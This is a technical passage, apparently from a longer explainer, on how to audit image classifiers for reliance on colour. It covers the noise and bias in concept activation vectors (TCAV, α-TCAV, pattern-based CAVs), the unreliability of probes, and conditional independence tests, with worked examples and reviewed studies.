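For example, an auditor might have 1,000 images for fitting CAVs and test one photograph whose underlying sensitivity μ is positive, at 5% of σ. Under the normal model, a single CAV fitted to all 1,000 images has a positive slope with probability 0.94. If the auditor instead fits 20 CAVs to 50 images each, each has a positive slope with probability only 0.64. The average of the 20 results is more reproducible than the result from the single CAV, with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.23, but it centres on 0.64.

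These are the expected TCAV scores for the whole class at a linear layer, because the directional derivative has the same sign for every photograph. One auditor might report a score of 0.94 for red and another 0.64, although they examined the same network with the same number of images. A TCAV score therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how many images they used to train each CAV.

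### Replacing the vote with a probability

α-TCAV, which Schnoor and colleagues introduced in May 2026, counts each photograph as Φ(αS) instead of 0 or 1, so the auditor has to choose α. Schnoor and colleagues derive two values from the noise in the CAV. Let τ be the standard deviation that a photograph's sensitivity would have if the auditor kept drawing new images and refitting the CAV. The auditor can estimate τ for each photograph from its gradient and the covariance of the CAV.

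With α = 1/τ, the photograph contributes Φ(S/τ). This is the probability that its underlying sensitivity is positive given the measured S, assuming the noise is normal and all values of that sensitivity were equally plausible beforehand. A photograph with S = 0.4 contributes 0.79 if τ is 0.5, but 0.54 if τ is 4. Ordinary TCAV would count it as 1 in both cases.

The other value of α is smaller by a factor of √(s − 1). It gives the same expected score as averaging s separate runs, but needs only one CAV fitted to all the images. Schnoor and colleagues prove that this score's variance is never larger than that of the average if the noise is normal and the auditor knows its covariance. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third smaller. This challenges Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split the images among several runs.

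In the bird experiments, which used a ResNet-18 network, ten attributes and ten classes, Schnoor and colleagues redrew the images and refitted the CAV 250 times in each setting. Ordinary TCAV scores varied the most, and the version of α-TCAV designed to match five averaged runs varied the least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so an auditor who only wants to know which attributes matter most would gain little from switching to α-TCAV. Switching would be more useful for reporting a number that others can reproduce.

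Even so, α-TCAV doesn't measure how strongly the network responds to a concept. With α = 1/τ, a tiny positive sensitivity contributes almost 1 if there are enough images to measure it precisely. The score for an exactly neutral photograph doesn't converge either. As N grows, S and τ shrink together, so Φ(S/τ) remains equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation stays at 0.29, which is lower than ordinary TCAV's 0.5 but still large. A fixed α, such as α = 1, would remove this noise as N grows, but the score would then depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations.

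### The choice of comparison images

Everything so far has concerned how many random images the auditor uses. Where they come from matters too, and a larger sample doesn't make this problem smaller. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the mean and covariance of a CAV fitted by difference of means:

mean = μ_concept − μ_other

covariance = Σ_concept / n_concept + Σ_other / n_other

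Here μ is the average activation of each kind of image, Σ is the covariance of the activations and n is the number of images. The sample sizes appear only in the covariance. Choosing different comparison images changes μ_other, and therefore the vector the CAV converges to.

In the earlier example, the layer has weights (3, −2). If the red images have an average activation of (6, 5) and the comparison images are street photographs with an average of (3, 1), the difference is (3, 4). This has the same direction as the CAV (0.6, 0.8), so the TCAV score is 1. If the comparison images are indoor photographs with an average of (4, 1), the difference is (2, 4), the slope is negative and the score is 0. Two auditors who chose these different comparison sets would get opposite answers, and adding more photographs of the same kinds would only make each auditor more confident.

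This dependence also occurs in real networks. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept, fitted on different datasets, could point in quite different directions. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that someone can manipulate TCAV scores by exploiting the dependence on comparison images.

The bird experiments in *α-TCAV* include a milder and more realistic case, in which some attributes are more common in some species than in others. The difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it therefore partly reflects species. Schnoor and colleagues also built a balanced version, which compares birds within each species and then averages the results. The two versions could give considerably different scores. For some of the smoothed methods, the error relative to the balanced version rose slightly as the number of images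 grew, because the CAV was converging on the unbalanced direction. An auditor testing red could similarly compare red and non-red vehicles of the same type.

### What more data can fix

More refits reduce the noise from individual batches of random images, and more random images per refit make each CAV steadier. Neither helps much once the concept images become the main source of noise. If the two kinds of image vary equally, the covariance formula gives a CAV variance proportional to 1/30 + 1/30 with 30 of each. Raising the number of random images to 10,000 lowers this to 1/30 + 1/10,000, which is roughly half. Adding 30 more concept images would then roughly halve it again. The 1/N law leaves out this limit because it treats the concept images as fixed.

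Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept images. Larger sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities, but their effect on the TCAV score was less predictable. An auditor who already has plenty of random images would probably benefit more from adding pictures of red things. More photographs of fire engines would probably help too if there are only a few dozen.

More data of the same kind will not correct a poor choice of comparison images or concept images, and it will not turn a count of signs into a measure of strength. If most of the "red" images show red vehicles, adding a thousand similar images will produce a very stable CAV that may partly represent vehicles.

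## When the concept vector picks up a correlated feature instead

A stable CAV can also point in the wrong direction because of how the auditor fits it. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates red images from the others, but a sensitivity test requires the direction in which activations move when something turns red. These directions can differ, and adding more images does not remove the difference.

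### Two axes, colour and shape

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to colour and one that responds to shape. The auditor's red images and comparison images have the same average shape activation, but the average colour activation is higher by 1 for the red images. The difference between the group averages is therefore (1, 0). Within each group, both activations have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8:

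Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Even among images of the same colour, those with a high colour activation usually have a high shape activation too. Bright lighting, for example, might raise both.

A linear discriminant is a standard linear classifier that multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of this matrix:

v ∝ Σ⁻¹ (1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

The classifier gives shape a negative weight, although the two groups have the same average shape activation. Subtracting 0.8 times the shape activation from the colour activation removes much of the variation that the two activations share. The standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the groups stays at 1. If the activations are normally distributed, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

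Suppose the class score depends on shape alone, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph. Turning a vehicle red would move its activations along (1, 0), which doesn't change the class score. But the CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.78, −0.62), so S is −0.62 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 0. The auditor would wrongly report that red always lowers the class score.

Subtracting one group average from the other gives a CAV of (1, 0), for which S is correctly 0. As a classifier, this vector is only 69% accurate, so an auditor who chose between the two CAVs by accuracy would pick the wrong one. With a limited number of images, the difference of means will be slightly off, perhaps (1, 0.01), and the TCAV score will be 1, so the auditor also has to check the size of S.

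Shape in this example is what statisticians call a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the label, but it improves predictions by correcting another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may predict the disease better if it adjusts for age. The paper also lists lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. A classifier trained to detect red paint might use the brightness of the sky to correct for the lighting, and its CAV would then partly represent skies.

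Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general form of this result. If two features have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and only the first is related to the label, the best possible classifier has weights

w ∝ (1, −c s₁/s₂)

With c = 0.8 and equal standard deviations, this is (1, −0.8). Most of the explanation methods analysed gave the suppressor some importance. That may be defensible when explaining the classifier, which does use the suppressor. But it is a mistake for a CAV, because the auditor wants to know how red changes the activations, not which activations help to detect red.

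### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed fitting the CAV the other way round. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activations. For a pattern-based CAV, the auditor predicts each activation from the concept label, with a separate regression for each neuron:

v = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

Here a is the activations and t is the label, +1 for images with the concept and −1 for images without it. With only two labels, the resulting vector points in the same direction as the difference of means. Each regression uses one neuron, so no neuron can receive a weight just because it corrects another.

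To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped parts such as beaks and wings on computer-generated birds. They took the difference between a pair's activations as the true direction for that concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three kinds of image, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses hinge loss. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

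They also trained three networks to recognise ten classes of bird, each defined by a single part, with the other parts chosen at random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores were all 0 or 1 in all three networks. With CAVs from linear classifiers, this was true of only one. The measure counts a TCAV score of 0 as a success, even though it would mean that the defining part lowers the class score. The comparison with true directions is therefore more convincing.

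### What a difference of means cannot remove

In the two-axis example, the difference of means was correct only because both groups had the same average shape. If many of the red images show fire engines, the groups might differ by (1, 0.5) instead. The CAV then points partly towards shape. For a model that uses shape alone, the two methods give these sensitivities:

| Difference between group averages | S with the linear discriminant | S with the difference of means |
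|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.62 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0 | 0.62 |

When the difference is (1, 0.5), the methods produce estimates of equal size and opposite sign, but neither effect exists. When it is (1, 0.8), the linear discriminant gives the right answer, but only because two errors happen to cancel. Real networks have the same problem. Rane and colleagues found that even pattern-based CAVs flagged an artefact that was absent from the model's training data.

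In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted pattern-based CAVs to photographs of celebrities. The CAVs for attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, pointed in similar directions. The researchers then added a penalty that pushes the CAVs for different concepts towards right angles. The CAVs became almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. An auditor using this method has to choose the penalty's weight carefully, because a very large penalty would probably produce perpendicular directions that no longer represent the concepts.

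Good separation is weak evidence that the new directions are right, since the linear discriminant above also separated the images well. Making the directions perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. Suppose the colour CAV is (1, 0.5) and the shape CAV is correct at (0, 1). Turning both by the same amount until they are perpendicular leaves each about 13 degrees off, including the shape CAV that was originally correct.

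### Probes that found a missing concept

Research on text classifiers had already shown that a probe can mislead badly. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a concept, then probed them for it. One classifier decided whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which tend to accompany contradictions. Its training examples contained none of these words. Another classifier detected number words in artificial sentences, and the concept was sentence length.

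They then trained probes on datasets with varying correlation between the concept and the classifier's own task. With no correlation, the two labels agreed for 50% of examples, and the probes were right about 50% of the time, as expected if the representation lacked the concept. As the correlation rose, the probes became more accurate, although the classifier had not changed. Like the earlier probe that predicted "red" from model A's answer, these probes could predict the concept label through the correlation alone. When the representation did contain the concept, accuracy was about 94.5% with no correlation and still rose as the correlation increased.

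One might hope that a probe would ignore other features if the concept alone were enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that it may not. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, as support vector machines do. Four images are enough to illustrate it:

| Image | Colour activation | Shape activation |
|---|---|---|
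| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Red | 3 | −1 |
| Not red | −1 | −1 |
| Not red | −3 | 1 |

Colour alone separates these images perfectly, with a margin of 1. A linear classifier that weights colour and shape equally puts all four images 1.41 from the boundary. This is the largest possible margin, so the resulting CAV represents shape as much as colour. The difference of means, (4, 0), represents only colour.

### How close ordinary vectors come to wrong ones

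Kumar and colleagues worked with concepts that their classifiers had no chance to learn. In November 2025, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined CAVs for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, including horses, cars and buildings. For each one, they also built a deliberately misaligned CAV. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing one.
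3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from other images without horses.

The second probe has never received an image of a horse. The researchers built the probes mentioned earlier this way, and those probes were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. The two kinds of CAV also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for sinks and toilets. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary CAV for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and that the one for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

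Some of the similarity follows from the procedure. Step 2 selects images on the horse side of the first probe's boundary, so a probe trained on them will tend to point in a similar direction whatever the first one learned. Some of the misclassified images might show cows, which share real features with horses. For both reasons, 0.62 probably overstates how much of an ordinary CAV represents irrelevant features.

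Three proposed measures can supplement or replace accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the auditor replaces the background of each test image with a random one that lacks the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures whether a change that should not matter, such as flipping the image, moves its activations along the CAV, v. If Δ is the resulting change in activations, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

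| How the CAV was fitted | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 0.14 |
| Matching the object's outline | 63% | 59% | 0.23 |

The ordinary CAVs lose most of their advantage over guessing, which would give 50%, once the background stops being informative. Part of the drop may come from the unnatural look of an object pasted onto a random scene. The difference of means does no better, and more training images did not improve its accuracy. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which gives a few counterexamples little influence. They describe CAVs computed this way as capturing every feature correlated with the concept.

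Robustness was above 0.9 for every method, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because in a layer with many thousands of activations it is nearly perpendicular to any particular change. For colour, an auditor can make the test more demanding by adding a change that should matter. Flipping a photograph of a red vehicle should hardly move its activations along the CAV for red, but converting it to greyscale should move them a long way back along it.

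### A high score for red in a network trained on triangles

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested how correlated concepts affect TCAV scores. They generated pictures of shapes in various colours and textures and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers. In another version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" also had a high TCAV score for the class.

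The researchers consider that score misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it evidently didn't need triangles to be red. This doesn't quite prove that red played no part, because every red shape in the altered data was a triangle, and the network could have learned to use red as an additional sign of one. Pictures of red striped squares would have tested this.

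Nicolson and colleagues also found that the scores for a concept can conflict between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the class score at one layer and lower it at another. Probes could identify shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, so probe accuracy did not reveal the conflict. In a melanoma classifier, "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, and the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether the classifier used rulers.

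The researchers measured how common such conflicts were by calculating a consistency score for each combination of concept and class. The score is 1 if the TCAV scores at all layers fall on the same side of the average for random CAVs, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. However, 23% of the combinations in the generated pictures and 14% of those in the photographs scored 0.5 or less. The researchers suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different components of a concept, so TCAV runs a different test at each layer.

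A CAV can also represent a concept in only one part of the picture. In a convolutional network, each activation corresponds to a position, so the auditor can divide the CAV by position and map the length of each piece. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs to red objects on the left, the lengths were greatest on the left. In the melanoma classifier, the CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the concept images made this CAV more accurate but only slightly more even across the picture.

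They recommend fitting CAVs at several layers, mapping how each CAV's length varies by position, and checking whether the CAVs for related concepts are as similar as expected. The CAV for "red" should normally have little in common with those for "ladder" or "lorry". It may well point away from those for "blue" and "green", as it did in the generated pictures, where each object had only one colour. An unexpected similarity between "red" and "ladder" would be a warning, but it wouldn't show whether the concept images or the network had caused it.

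### Building a set of colour images

The auditor can distinguish these causes by using concept images that differ only in colour, most directly by showing the same objects in several colours. For example, the auditor might render each of 40 3D vehicle models in red, yellow, blue and white, from the same angles and against the same backgrounds. Every shape then appears equally often in each colour, so shape no longer contributes to the difference between the group averages.

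Lighting and texture should also be matched across colours. If the red vehicles are glossy and the others are matt, the CAV may partly represent gloss. Lighting can vary between vehicles, which helps the CAV work for more than one kind of scene, but each vehicle should appear in the same light in every colour. Brightness is harder to match because yellow paint is usually lighter than red. Including light and dark shades of each colour reduces this difference. If the auditor recolours photographs with software, the red versions should go through the same process as the rest, or traces of the editing could separate the groups.

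Plain patches of colour, like those Kim and colleagues used, are easier to match, but a red patch may not move activations in the same direction as red paint on a lorry. The auditor can check this by keeping some vehicles out of the set. Turning one of them red should move its activations forward along the CAV, and changing the background or lighting should have little effect.

Matching the images does not correct a linear classifier's error. Within each colour, activations along the two axes in the example still vary together from vehicle to vehicle, so the covariance remains 0.8 and the linear discriminant still gives (1, −0.8). The auditor should therefore use the difference of means with a matched set, or subtract each vehicle's average activation across its colours before training a classifier.

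Suppose the matched set still gives a difference of (1, 0.5). The choice of vehicles can't be the cause, because the same shapes appear in every colour. If lighting, texture and brightness are matched too, the "shape" neuron must itself respond to red, perhaps because most of the fire engines in the training data were red. A class score that depends only on this neuron will then rise when a vehicle is recoloured red. The sensitivity of 0.45, which was an error when the red images contained more fire engines, now correctly indicates that the class score responds to colour.

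## Testing whether predictions depend on colour once the label and other concepts are fixed

An auditor can also test for reliance on colour without a CAV or any access to the network's layers. The only requirement is a table that gives the true label, the colour and the classifier's prediction for each photograph in the audit set. The auditor then checks whether colour still helps to predict the classifier's output among vehicles with the same true label. The null hypothesis is that it does not:

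Ŷ ⟂ C | Y

Here Ŷ is the prediction, C is the colour and Y is the true label. The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given", so the formula means that the prediction is independent of the colour given the label, a property called conditional independence.

### Comparing vehicles of the same class

In the audit set of 1,000 vehicles, models A and B output "fire engine" at these rates:

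| True label | A, red | A, non-red | B, red | B, non-red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Other vehicle | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

Model A's gap of 64 percentage points disappears, while model B has a gap of 100 points in both classes.

To get a p-value, the auditor can use a permutation test, as in Robust CAV, but shuffle the colours separately among the fire engines and among the other vehicles. This removes any connection between colour and prediction within each class but keeps each one's connection with the label.

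*UNMASK* uses half of this comparison as a quick screen for text classifiers. It takes the examples in which a cue is present but the true label is not the one that usually goes with it, and checks whether the classifier outputs the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. For red, these examples are the 50 red vehicles that are not fire engines. Model A labels 5 of them "fire engine" and model B labels all 50. A model that used this label only for vehicles with both red paint and a ladder would probably pass the screen, since it wouldn't mislabel a red van. Its reliance on colour would show only on the non-red fire engines.

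### When colour and class never disagree

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the 50 non-red fire engines and the 50 red vehicles of other kinds. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of fire engines of either colour. With 450 red fire engines and 50 non-red ones, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the colours is 4.5 percentage points. Raising the number of red fire engines to 10,000 would reduce this only to 4.3 points, but adding 50 non-red ones would reduce it to 3.3. Auditors therefore have to plan the size of an audit around the rare groups.

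If every fire engine is red and nothing else is, both rare groups are empty. Model B is then right about every photograph, and so is a model that recognises fire engines perfectly by their ladders. The two models produce identical tables of labels, colours and predictions, so no test on such a table can distinguish them, however many photographs it covers. The null hypothesis is true for model B because colour never varies among vehicles with the same label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) lists values that never occur in the data as one reason a prediction can seem independent of something that affects it. The auditor has to find photographs of non-red fire engines or make some by editing.

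An auditor with only one of the rare groups can test for only one kind of error. With red vans but no lime-yellow fire engines, for example, they could find out whether red paint causes false alarms but not whether the classifier misses fire engines in other colours.

A classifier that makes no mistakes causes a similar problem, even if the rare groups are large. It gives every vehicle in a class the same label, so the label can't vary with colour within that class. This is partly reassuring, since the classifier evidently recognises non-red fire engines. But colour might still shift its class scores and bring some photographs close to a change of label. Testing the scores instead of the final labels can reveal this.

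### How ladders can make a model look colour-dependent

A third model might output "fire engine" exactly when a ladder is visible, without using colour. Suppose ladders are visible on 90% of the red fire engines but 50% of the others, perhaps because the departments with lime-yellow engines run more vehicles without ladders. The model outputs "fire engine" for 405 of the 450 red engines and 25 of the 50 non-red ones, a gap of 40 percentage points.

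A test of prediction and colour given the label will correctly reject the null hypothesis, although the model doesn't rely on colour. Fixing the label removed one reason for the association and left another in place. If the auditor has also labelled the photographs for ladders, splitting the fire engines once more solves the problem:

| Fire engines | Number | Model outputs "fire engine" |
|---|---|---|
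| Red, ladder visible | 405 | 100% |
| Non-red, ladder visible | 25 | 100% |
| Red, no ladder visible | 45 | 0% |
| Non-red, no ladder visible | 25 | 0% |

Colour now makes no difference in either comparison. But the 50 non-red engines are now split into two groups of 25, and every further concept divides them again. The label and ten yes-or-no concepts have 2,048 possible combinations, more than there are photographs. If nobody labelled the ladders, the auditor can't hold them fixed.

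Fixing too many concepts can hide a classifier's reliance on colour. If the auditor also fixes "has fire brigade livery", and nearly all vehicles in that livery are red, colour will hardly vary within a group and the test will have little power.

A simulation in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) illustrates both problems. The researchers generated DNA sequences and tested which units of a network carried information about each sequence's activity. Some irrelevant units responded to patterns that tended to occur alongside relevant ones. With enough data, testing each unit alone flagged at least one irrelevant unit in nearly every run, while conditional tests kept the rate of such errors near 5%. But when two relevant units responded to patterns with a correlation of 0.9, each gave little information beyond what the other gave,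 and the conditional tests needed at least 2,000 sequences to detect them reliably. Testing the pair as a group worked with as few as 200. An auditor could also test "red" and "orange" together, but a positive result would show only that the classifier's predictions depend on one or both.

### Conditional tests on skin lesion classifiers

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied label-conditioned tests to 23 skin-lesion classifiers to find out whether the classifiers used the features dermatologists look for in melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and whether they also used proxies.

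The argument for the method is causal. If two quantities are associated, either one influences the other or something else influences both (Reichenbach's common cause principle). A lesion's diagnosis influences how it looks. It also influences what a classifier predicts, through the training images and the weights learned from them. Once the diagnosis is fixed, the only remaining route from a feature to the prediction is the classifier itself, so any remaining association means the classifier uses the feature.

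This argument requires the feature under test to be independent of every other feature of the image. The ladder example violates that requirement, and Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that features people can name usually overlap. The length of a lesion's border, for instance, contains information about its area. In a follow-up, *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022), Penzel, Reimers and colleagues concede that the method can't show that changing a feature would change the prediction. It can only show that some information in the feature reaches the prediction, which is a weaker finding than reliance.

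The method can also miss reliance on colour, because effects on individual images may cancel out. Suppose a classifier outputs "fire engine" for red vehicles that face left and for non-red vehicles that face right. If half the vehicles of each colour and class face each way, it outputs "fire engine" for 50% of every group, and the test finds no difference. Yet repainting a red vehicle another colour would always change the classifier's output. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* describes this gap between distributions and individual images as a fundamental limit of observed data, although training models to satisfy conditional independence made their predictions more stable in practice.

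Reimers and colleagues used three tests, each at a significance level of 0.01:

- Partial correlation subtracts each label's average from the feature and from the prediction, then measures how well a straight line relates the remainders. It detects only features that tend to push the prediction up or down.
- The fast conditional independence test (FCIT) uses decision trees to check whether one variable helps to predict the other. It can find curved relationships, but it isn't strictly a test of dependence and has known failure cases.
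- The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) examines the same remainders as partial correlation but can detect many more kinds of pattern. Its results depend on a setting called the kernel width.

They counted a feature as used if at least two tests flagged it. As negative controls, they chose four features that should contain little or no useful information: the angle of the lesion in the picture, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's position in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. Counting the results in their published tables gives:

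| Feature | Classifiers tested | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC | At least two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four control features together | 4 × 23 = 92 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Lesion colour score | 23 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 23 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 23 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Colourful patches | 23 | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

At this significance level, a test should produce about one false alarm in 92 results. HSIC flagged 12, although some of these may be real dependences. Archive positions are consecutive within each source, so they can reveal where an image came from. Penzel and colleagues later gave this explanation when two of their own models seemed to use the position. Symmetry about a random axis also overlaps with asymmetry, which doctors consider. The lesion's angle was the cleanest control, and no test flagged it for any classifier.

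The test results differed most for dermoscopic structures, which are small patterns visible through a skin microscope. HSIC flagged them for 20 classifiers and partial correlation for 4. Reimers and colleagues suggest that lesions with many structures are harder to classify but no more likely to receive any particular label.

A detected dependence may reflect only a shared change in spread. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example of two quantities that are independent given a third, although both vary more when the third is large. Subtracting averages doesn't remove this shared change. If both the number of structures and the classifier's score vary more among melanomas than among other lesions, large remainders will tend to occur in the same images. HSIC can detect this pattern even if the two are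 independent within each group. Shuffling the values within each label, as Penzel and colleagues did, would correct for this, but shuffling them all together, as Reimers and colleagues describe, would not.

### What the colour results mean

Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifiers made little use of lesion colour. They tested a score that counts how many of six colours, such as red, black and blue-grey, appear anywhere in the lesion. They counted a colour if even one pixel fell within its range of hue, saturation and brightness, so a slight change in lighting could add or remove a colour. A classifier might respond strongly to dark brown and still give predictions that are independent of this count, so the result is weak evidence about colour in general.

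The finding also didn't hold for other models. Penzel and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, using more than 33,000 images, and found that both relied heavily on the same colour score. The studies differed in their networks, training data and tests, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

The evidence on colourful patches looks much stronger, because at least two tests flagged them for 22 of the 23 classifiers. These large patches appear beside the lesion in many photographs from a study of children's moles. Every image with a patch shows a harmless lesion, so the result depends on comparing harmless lesions with and without patches. More than 9,000 of the 10,000 images came from the children's study. If the images without patches came more often from other sources, a classifier that responded to children's skin or to a particular camera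 would also appear to use the patches.

Skin colour has the same difficulty. Reimers and colleagues measured it from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the picture, whose colour also depends on the lighting and the camera. At least two tests flagged skin colour for all six classifiers of seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, but for only two of the nine melanoma classifiers from the same research group.

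A majority vote gives limited protection because all three tests can be wrong together if a feature is associated with something else that the classifier uses. The 23 classifiers aren't independent either, since the nine for melanoma use only three network designs, each with three ways of combining predictions for altered copies of an image.

A vote among the tests is more useful when one of them malfunctions. Penzel and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten threes from eights, and one of their three tests flagged nearly all of the 20 features throughout training. They treated this as a failure because the other two tests flagged fewer. In a simpler experiment with 100 independent inputs, only two of which determined the label, the tests eventually flagged 2% of the inputs. The causal argument requires this independence, but features of real photographs are rarely independent.

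### Three null hypotheses about a concept

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) develops tests that fix other concepts instead of the label. The tests use continuous scores instead of yes-or-no annotations. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, converts a photograph and the word "red" into two lists of numbers, and the dot product of the lists is the photograph's score for red. An auditor can also use a CAV in place of the list for the word. With either method, the score may partly reflect something other than red.

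For each concept, they define three null hypotheses:

- Marginal: across all images, the prediction is independent of the concept's score.
- Conditional: the prediction is independent of the concept's score given the scores for all the other concepts under test.
- Single-image: for one particular image, fixing the concept's score makes no difference to the distribution of predictions, given some of its other scores.

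To test the single-image hypothesis for red, the auditor might begin with the photograph's score for "ladder". The auditor generates many internal representations that share this score and runs the final part of the classifier on each, then does the same with representations that also share the photograph's score for "red". If the two sets of predictions have the same distribution, the photograph's red score makes no difference to the prediction once its ladder score is known.

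Teneggi and Sulam also show that zero sensitivity does not imply marginal independence. In the earlier example with colour and shape axes, a class score that depends on shape alone has zero slope along the colour axis. But colour and shape activations rise and fall together, so the score is still associated with colour. The conditional hypothesis accounts for this association if shape is among the other concepts held fixed.

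### Betting against independence

These tests work as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor begins with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new observation:

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t)

Here K_t is the wealth after t bets, v_t is the fraction staked and κ_t is the payoff, which lies between −1 and 1. The auditor must design the payoff so that it averages zero if the null hypothesis is true.

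In the marginal test, each bet uses two photographs. The auditor swaps their "red" scores and checks whether the real pairs of score and prediction fit the pattern in earlier photographs better than the swapped pairs do. Neither fits better on average if colour and prediction are independent, but if they are dependent, the real pairs tend to fit better and the wealth grows. In the conditional test, the auditor instead replaces each photograph's "red" score with a random value that is plausible given its other concept scores.

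The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 0.05 level. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth stays at 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the auditor checks. With an ordinary p-value, checking after every photograph and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false positives.

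Stronger dependence usually leads to faster rejection. If the stake were always 0.5 and the payoff always 0.2, the wealth would grow by 10% per bet and pass 20 after 32 bets. With a payoff of 0.05, it would take 122 bets. Teneggi and Sulam use the speed of rejection to rank concepts by importance, but they have no guarantees about rejection times. Speed also depends on how well the test suits the form of the dependence and how much a concept varies in the audit set. A colour that is rare in the photographs could rank low even if the classifier responds to it strongly.

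When testing several concepts, the procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the concepts flagged. With m concepts, the wealth threshold is m/α for the first concept flagged, m/(2α) for the second, and so on. For 20 concepts at the 0.05 level, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and 133. The guarantee holds even if the concepts are correlated.

### Counting coloured digits

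To check the tests against known answers, Teneggi and Sulam generated pictures of coloured digits in a four-by-four grid. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, and the number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros. Blue twos and purple sevens were independent of the red threes. They trained a network on 50,000 pictures to count each kind of digit, and it was more than 99% accurate. The network had to use colour to distinguish the red threes from the orange ones.

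The next experiment tested whether the predicted number of red threes depended on the predicted numbers of the other digits. The marginal test kept false positives for blue twos and purple sevens within the intended rate. The conditional test used a Gaussian kernel, which can detect general differences between distributions, and this version correctly found that blue zeros add nothing once the other digits are known. With only 100 pictures, however, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

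The version with a linear kernel almost never rejected the null hypothesis for any digit. A linear kernel compares only simple averages, so it can treat two different distributions as identical, even with more data. An auditor who used it would almost always have missed the digits that mattered. It also failed to reject in a simpler simulation with a known formula, however strong the dependence was. A negative result therefore needs a check that the same test, with the same kernel, can detect a known dependence.

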